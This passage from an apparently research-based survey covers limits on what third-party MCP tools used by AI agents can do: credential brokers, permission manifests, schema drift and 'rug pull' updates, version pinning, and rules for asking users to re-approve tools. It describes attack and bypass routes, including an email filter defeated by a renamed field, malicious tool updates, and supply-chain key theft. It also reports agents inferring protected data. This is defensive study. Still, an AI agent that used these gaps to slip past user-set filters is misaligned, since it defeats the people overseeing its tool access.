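The network restriction has two weak points. AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites when the server starts, and the firewall checks only those addresses. Many unrelated websites share an address, so a server may be able to reach more sites than the user approved. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it switches on the firewall. Some packages run code during installation, and that code could apparently use the network freely. Installing the package in advance, in a container without the user's files or passwords, would avoid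 this.

### Who holds the credential

Brokers matter because many credentials work for anyone who has them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a service that receives a fixed API key (a long password for programs) cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for AI agents in healthcare. A proxy runs in a separate container beside each agent and holds all the keys. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent, or any library function in the agent's process, can misuse the proxy within its rules but cannot copy the keys. The proxy cannot identify which function sent a request, so every tool in that process must share one set of rules.

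Many designs keep the credential from the agent but give it to the tool. In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), a separate proxy holds the tokens for the language model, but the GitHub MCP server holds the token for GitHub. That is reasonable when the company trusts the server. With a third party's server, the same layout would give the credential to the program the company needs to restrict.

Kodathala's gateway can have the same problem. It approves a call, inserts a secret into it and then forwards it, so a third-party tool at the other end would receive the secret. AgentBound passes approved environment variables to the server, and these often contain API keys. The researchers estimate that 79.6% of 296 popular servers read such variables.

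To limit the tool, the broker has to perform the operation itself, as in the email example. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a local broker that makes web requests and runs commands on remote computers without revealing the keys. The paper describes a working prototype but only a plan for evaluating it.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a broker that holds the credential for a business system and translates each call into an operation on particular records and fields. The data owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's developer can only reduce it. The broker can refuse a call, narrow a search or remove fields from the answer before the agent receives it.

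The researchers ran 3,621 trials with four language models and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or appeared in its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% for agents that had only written instructions and 0.2% for agents with the broker.

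With the broker, the agents also fulfilled a smaller share of tasks, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. But the share they completed usefully and without a violation rose by 21.8 percentage points, with each group of related trials weighted equally, so many of the tasks fulfilled without the broker probably involved a violation. In four trials with the broker, the agent inferred a protected value it had never received, so removing a field does not always keep its contents secret.

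The researchers work for Redpanda Data and based the prototype on the company's own product. They also assumed that the code that translates calls could be trusted, and they excluded attacks through the software supply chain. The trials are therefore good evidence that a broker can restrain an agent, but they do not show how well it restrains a dishonest tool. The design of Dr. Android and Mr. Hide is still the best evidence for that.

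### Who writes the policy

Someone still has to decide what each tool may do. This is easy for the email tool because the company knows its own domain, but harder for a tool that reads files, since the right folder changes with the task. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) argues that MCP applications are harder to limit than mobile apps because they connect agents to many kinds of resources and have no single well-defined use.

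The tool's own description is a poor basis for a policy. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed in a March blog post that these labels are hints. Unlike Android, which enforced what a developer declared in the manifest, MCP doesn't enforce the labels, so a server can delete files through a tool labelled read-only.

Several groups have used language models to write the rules. Progent can have a model draft them from the user's request, according to *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026). The accuracy figures for such methods vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

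- *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had a model sort tools into categories using only their descriptions and argument lists. It agreed with human labels for 69.0% of 100 new tools. The researchers had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools.
- *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) had a model assign permissions in 60 cases that people had checked. It matched 97.1% of the individual decisions, and 98.8% after the reviewers had settled their disagreements with it.
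- Bühler and colleagues had models read each server's source code and write its AgentBound manifest. They report an accuracy of 80.9% from developers' replies and about 96% from a comparison with manifests written by hand.

The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not answer. The 80.9% acceptance rate comes from the 21 who reached a decision, of whom 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it. Even if those who answered were typical, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is about 58% to 95%.

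The 96% is the share of yes-or-no decisions that were correct, out of 17 for each of 48 servers. Most servers need only a few capabilities, so many of these decisions are easy. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) fully matched the handwritten version. The models left out 23 capabilities that the researchers had included, although no developer who replied had reported anything missing. A short reply that a manifest looks correct is therefore weak evidence.

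The models also granted six capabilities that the handwritten manifests did not include. At these rates, an agent with ten servers would lack about five capabilities it needs and have about one it doesn't. The user would discover a missing capability when a tool failed, and could then add it. An unnecessary capability causes no failure, so reviewers of a generated policy should look first at what it allows.

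## Keeping a tool wrapper valid when the tool changes

A call filter's rules fit the version of the tool that its author had in view. The tool's developer can publish a different version the next day, and several parts of it may have changed:

| What can change | Example | Visible in the server's tool list? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | send_email becomes send_message | Yes |
| Description | New instructions for the language model | Yes |
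| Argument schema, the formal list of arguments the tool accepts | The field "to" becomes "recipients" | Yes |
| Code, including the packages it depends on | The tool starts sending hidden copies | No |
| Service behind the tool | The operator moves it to another host | No |

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a malicious change to a tool after it has been approved. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signing tool definitions, describes a provider that gains the user's trust with a harmless version and then alters it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists swapped descriptions, redirected services and malicious dependencies among the methods. But an honest developer's routine update can also make a policy ineffective.

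### A renamed field

The email filter described earlier allowed a call if every address in "to", "cc" and "bcc" was at example.org, and otherwise refused it. Suppose the tool's developer renames "to" as "recipients". The agent reads the new schema and makes this call:

```
send_email(recipients = ["eve@example.net"], subject = "Report", text = "...")
```

The filter finds no addresses in the three fields it knows. In most programming languages, a test of whether every item in an empty list meets a condition returns "true", so the filter allows the call. The words "otherwise refuse" at the end of the rule make no difference. A stricter rule would avoid this:

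```
allow send_email
    if it has no arguments except to, cc, bcc, subject and text
    and "to" contains at least one address
    and every address in to, cc and bcc is at example.org
otherwise refuse
```

The table compares both rules with a filter that allows everything except a send_email call with an outside address in "to", "cc" or "bcc":

| Change in the tool | Allow by default | Refuse by default, original rule | Refuse by default, strict rule |
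|---|---|---|---|
| "to" becomes "recipients" | Outside addresses pass | Outside addresses pass | All email stops |
| New optional field "forward_to" | Outside addresses in it pass | Outside addresses in it pass | Only calls that use the field fail |
| send_email becomes send_message | Outside addresses pass | All email stops | All email stops |
| New code adds a hidden copy | Copy goes out | Copy goes out | Copy goes out |

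Under the strict rule, an unexpected change breaks a feature, which the user will notice. The same was true when Dr. Android's rewriter missed a call. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for programs that filter MCP calls, requires every component to deny a call when an error occurs. This requirement would not have helped the original email rule, because no error occurred.

New optional fields are a more common problem than renamed fields. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *MCPEvol-Bench* that adding an optional argument was among the six most frequent kinds of change to MCP tools, while removing a required argument was not.

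A call's effect can also change when the agent omits an argument whose default differs between versions. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent two versions of GitHub's MCP server the same request to create a repository, specifying only its name. Version 1.4 asked GitHub for a private repository and version 1.3 for a public one. An agent creating a private repository can correctly omit the privacy setting after reading version 1.4's description, but the repository will be public if the operator returns to version 1.3 before the call runs. When the call included `private: true`, both versions kept the repository private. A policy should therefore require the agent to state every setting that affects security.

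A tool's behavior can change even when its schema stays the same. Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, let a call modify the database in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. This update fixed a fault, but a filter could just as easily miss a harmful change.

### From missed updates to unreviewed ones

AppGuard's update problem put users at risk of running an outdated app. A wrapper outside the tool avoids this problem because it leaves the publisher's package and signature intact, so new versions install normally and bring their security fixes. However, they also bring new arguments and code that nobody has compared with the policy.

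A developer who instead edits a copy of the tool to add checks faces the same problems as one who rewrites an Android app. The publisher's new releases will not contain those checks, so the developer has to add them again, test the result and distribute it for every release. Having the source code does make the editing easier than rewriting bytecode. The edited copy also no longer matches the publisher's hash or signature.

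A broker between the tool and the mail service is less affected by the tool's updates because it checks the service's delivery list, which stays the same when the tool's developer renames an argument. The broker would need updating if the mail service changed its interface.

### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. Of the tools in the earliest versions, developers had modified 32.5% and removed 22.1% by the latest versions.

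Over shorter periods, most servers change little. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, including 3.3% whose description changed. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. These figures cannot show how often a policy would stop matching, because registry descriptions are limited to 100 characters and the entries don't include tool definitions.

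In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had "silently" changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. About nine in ten of these had a rewritten description, which is often harmless. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

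The best evidence about argument schemas comes from Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee's *SchemaCaps* (2026). They installed 604 releases of 39 servers and compared the tools before and after 565 updates. Developers had changed 1,197 schemas. After 580 of these changes, every old call was still valid, so a test for broken calls would have missed them. But 412 of the 580 also allowed something new, such as an extra argument or a wider range of values.

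Many of the additions were harmless, such as a limit on the number of results, but at least 76 gave the agent more control over what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A policy that allows a command because it is safe in one shell may be wrong to allow it in another.

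These changes were concentrated in a few servers. An automatic labeller flagged 84 changes as giving the agent more control, and 62 of them were in two servers. The sample consisted of official and popular servers that run locally, so its rates may not apply to other servers.

Hosted tools often become unavailable. Liu and colleagues tested hosted servers every week and saw the share that worked fall from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 1,000 randomly chosen registry entries, 40 could not be reached in October 2026 and 119 could not be reached in November. Some of these servers may have been down only briefly, so the figures don't show how many their developers had abandoned.

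### What happens after approval

In 2025, *ETDI* warned that MCP clients (the applications that connect agents to servers) usually did not recheck a tool after the user approved it. Ameur and colleagues found little improvement by September 2026. They built a server that changed its file-reading tool during a session. The new schema removed the tool's restriction to one folder and added a web address where it could send data. They ran four products against this server and assessed four others from source code or documentation.

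Of the eight products, the behaviour of six could be determined, and none of those six asked for new approval after a tool changed. VS Code, a code editor, identifies an approved tool by its name, so the approval stays in force when the schema changes. Vercel's AI SDK, a programming library, can check for changed tools, but only if developers turn the check on. Another product, the security scanner mcp-scan, compared only descriptions until its developers removed that check.

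Attackers have also altered tools that people already used, such as the email package postmark-mcp, mentioned earlier. In September, Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers had compromised two packages from MemOS, which provides memory for AI agents, and added programs that stole developers' passwords and keys. A call filter would not stop such a program, because it can run without a call from the agent.

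The sources here include no rate for malicious updates. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for known forms of hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The search would have missed disguised instructions, but careless changes are probably much more common than hostile ones.

### Pinning, hashes and signatures

The simplest protection is a version pin, a setting that limits installation to one exact release, but that release's dependencies may still change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reported on a test at the security company Corelight in which a server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library. The launcher had ignored the project's lock file, which lists every dependency with its hash, and had fetched whatever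 versions the package index offered at the time.

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from its lock file and starting that copy directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages never changed. But in one frozen server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Freezing therefore brings back the Android problem of missed security fixes. Corelight's James Lagermann, who maintains some MCP servers, has them checked for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Most users wouldn't do that much work.

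Even a complete lock file cannot prevent an outside service's behaviour from changing. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test inputs to 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven gave different responses although their version pins had not changed. A hash of the tool definition would not reveal this change, because the definition stays the same.

ProbeID instead records a tool's responses to test inputs when the user first accepts the tool, and later compares them with new responses. In an experiment with an agent, this reduced the tasks that used corrupted tool output from 15 to 9 of 16. The method misses changes that the test inputs don't trigger, and it misses a tool that gives the right answer while secretly sending the data elsewhere.

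As on Android, a valid signature doesn't mean a package is safe. Some package indexes also publish provenance, a signed record of how and where a package was built. In August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a developer tool, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described a similar case the next month. Provenance would expose a copy from an unknown builder, but it doesn't help when an attacker gains control of the genuine publishing process.

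### When to ask the user again

A client can store a hash of each approved tool definition and ask the user to approve the tool again when the hash changes. This takes little computation, but it produces many approval requests because even correcting a spelling mistake in a description changes the hash.

Ameur and colleagues propose comparing what the old and new schemas allow. Let A(S) be the set of argument values that schema S accepts, with declared defaults filled in for missing arguments. The usual test for compatibility and the test for approval then run in opposite directions:

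```
Old calls still work:         A(old) ⊆ A(new)
The approval can continue:    A(new) ⊆ A(old)
```

A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B. Desktop Commander's new shell argument passes the first test because old calls still work, but it fails the second because the new schema accepts shell names that the old one rejected. A change that only narrows the accepted values passes the second test, so the approval continues without a question.

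The researchers applied four rules to the same 565 updates. The averages below are calculated from their counts for third-party servers.

| When the client asks again | Questions in all | Average per third-party update | What passes without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | 8.3 | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | 4.9 | The same, and new descriptions |
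| An old call might fail | 617 | 2.6 | The 412 changes that allow something new |
| The schema might allow something new | 645 | 2.7 | Changed behaviour and new descriptions |

Under every rule, the 907 newly added tools also trigger questions. The last rule is clearly better than the third because it catches all 412 changes with 28 more questions. The choice between the last rule and the first is less clear, because a hostile developer could hide new behaviour behind a schema change that only narrows the arguments, and the last rule would let the approval continue.

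Ameur and colleagues did not test how people answer these questions. Users who see several questions after an update may approve them all, as they probably did with Aurasium's warnings about native code. A client could make its questions more specific than those warnings, for example by stating that the tool can now choose the shell.

Approvals can also go out of date while a call is waiting. Kim and Kang tested six waiting calls during a server change. Three were still safe on the replacement version, and three would have made private data public. Requiring the exact original version stopped all six, while approving the replacement for every call let all six through. Their system checked the effect of each call and allowed only the safe ones, but it requires someone to write and review a profile of each tool's code.

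### What a registry name guarantees

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry ties a server's name to an account or web domain. According to the MCP publishing guide, only someone who controls the GitHub account "alice" can publish under a name beginning with io.github.alice. A stranger therefore can't take over the name without also taking over the account.

According to Model Context Protocol's guide to remote servers, the registry does not verify that a publisher controls the address listed for a hosted server. The publishers of the 370 servers that moved to another host could therefore keep the servers' names without proving that they controlled the new address.

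Publishers of MCPB bundles, a package format for MCP servers, must include a SHA-256 hash of the file. Model Context Protocol's page on package types adds that the registry doesn't validate this hash. The hash protects users only if the installing program checks the downloaded file against it. Publishers can also identify a container image by its digest, a hash of its contents, instead of by a version tag, which they could later move to a different image.

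The registry's largest omission is tool definitions. Kraishan found none in any of its 72,606 version records, so a client cannot use the registry to learn which arguments changed. Kraishan recommends that the registry store a version of each tool definition and that clients ask for new consent when a server moves to another host.

### Is the protocol taking over the wrapper's job?

Unlike Android 6.0, which took over part of AppGuard's job, the MCP revision of July 28, 2026 gives wrappers better information but leaves most decisions to them. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists several relevant changes:

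- Clients can subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed. The specification says that servers "should" send these notices, so a client cannot rely on receiving them.
- Each tool list states how long clients may treat it as current. A wrapper can fetch the list again after that time and compare it with the approved version.
- Calls to hosted servers carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the whole message. A rule about email recipients still has to examine the arguments.
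- Schemas may use more of the JSON Schema language, including conditions that link several arguments. This lets developers describe tools more precisely, but it also makes it harder to determine whether a new schema allows more than the old one.

A server can also pause a call to ask the user for confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to do this before a query deletes data, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the revision. The server decides when to ask, so this helps honest developers prevent accidents but does not restrain dishonest ones.

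The revision came with a promise to keep deprecated protocol features for at least twelve months. The promise covers only MCP itself, not the tools that use it, so a tool's developer may still rename an argument without notice.

MCP has no equivalent of the operating system and app store through which Google enforced Android's permissions, and servers have been slow to adopt the revised protocol. Four months after the revision, Wang and colleagues could determine the protocol version of 549 hosted servers, of which 400 (73%) still answered only in the older form.

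Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* describes Microsoft's plans for a Windows registry of MCP servers that would require signed code and declared privileges and restrict silent changes to tool definitions. This would be closer to what Android 6.0 did, because Windows could refuse to run a server that broke the rules. Until such controls are common, users need a wrapper that compares each tool with the version they approved.

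### Which Android failures to expect again

The last column rates the evidence for the answer about agent tools.

| Android failure | Cause | Does the cause exist for agent tools? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store updates did not install | Re-signing changed the app's certificate | Not for an outside wrapper; a patched copy needs new work for each release | Strong for outside wrappers, which leave the package unchanged; no measurements for patched copies |
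| Users kept versions with known flaws | Someone had to rewrite each update | Yes, if the user freezes the tool | Moderate: one company's test, with 40 outdated packages in one server |
| Android updates broke monitors | Monitors relied on interfaces that Google could change | Yes, because developers can change tool schemas at any time | Strong: 1,197 changed schemas in 565 updates |
| Some calls bypassed the monitor | Its list of methods was incomplete | Yes, through new arguments or other tools with the same abilities | Strong for new arguments; moderate for other tools, from one test with two agent programs |
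| Native code could disable the monitor | The app and monitor shared a process | Yes, for tools that run inside the agent's process | Moderate: it follows from shared memory, but the tests did not include a hostile tool |
| The broker became a valuable target | It held permissions for many apps | Yes, if one broker holds the credentials for many tools | Moderate: it follows from the design, without measurements of actual harm |
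| Rewritten apps refused to run | They detected the new signature | Not for an outside wrapper | Moderate: the package is unchanged, but nobody has surveyed tools that detect wrappers |
| Apps crashed or lost features | They could not handle a refused call | Yes, agents complete fewer tasks when a wrapper refuses calls | Moderate: two experiments with simulated tasks |
| Users could not judge warnings | The warnings did not explain the likely harm | Probably, when clients ask for approval again | Weak: researchers counted the questions but did not test people's answers |
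| The platform replaced part of the monitor | Google controlled Android and its main store | Only partly, because MCP leaves enforcement to clients and servers | Moderate: none of six products asked again after a schema change |
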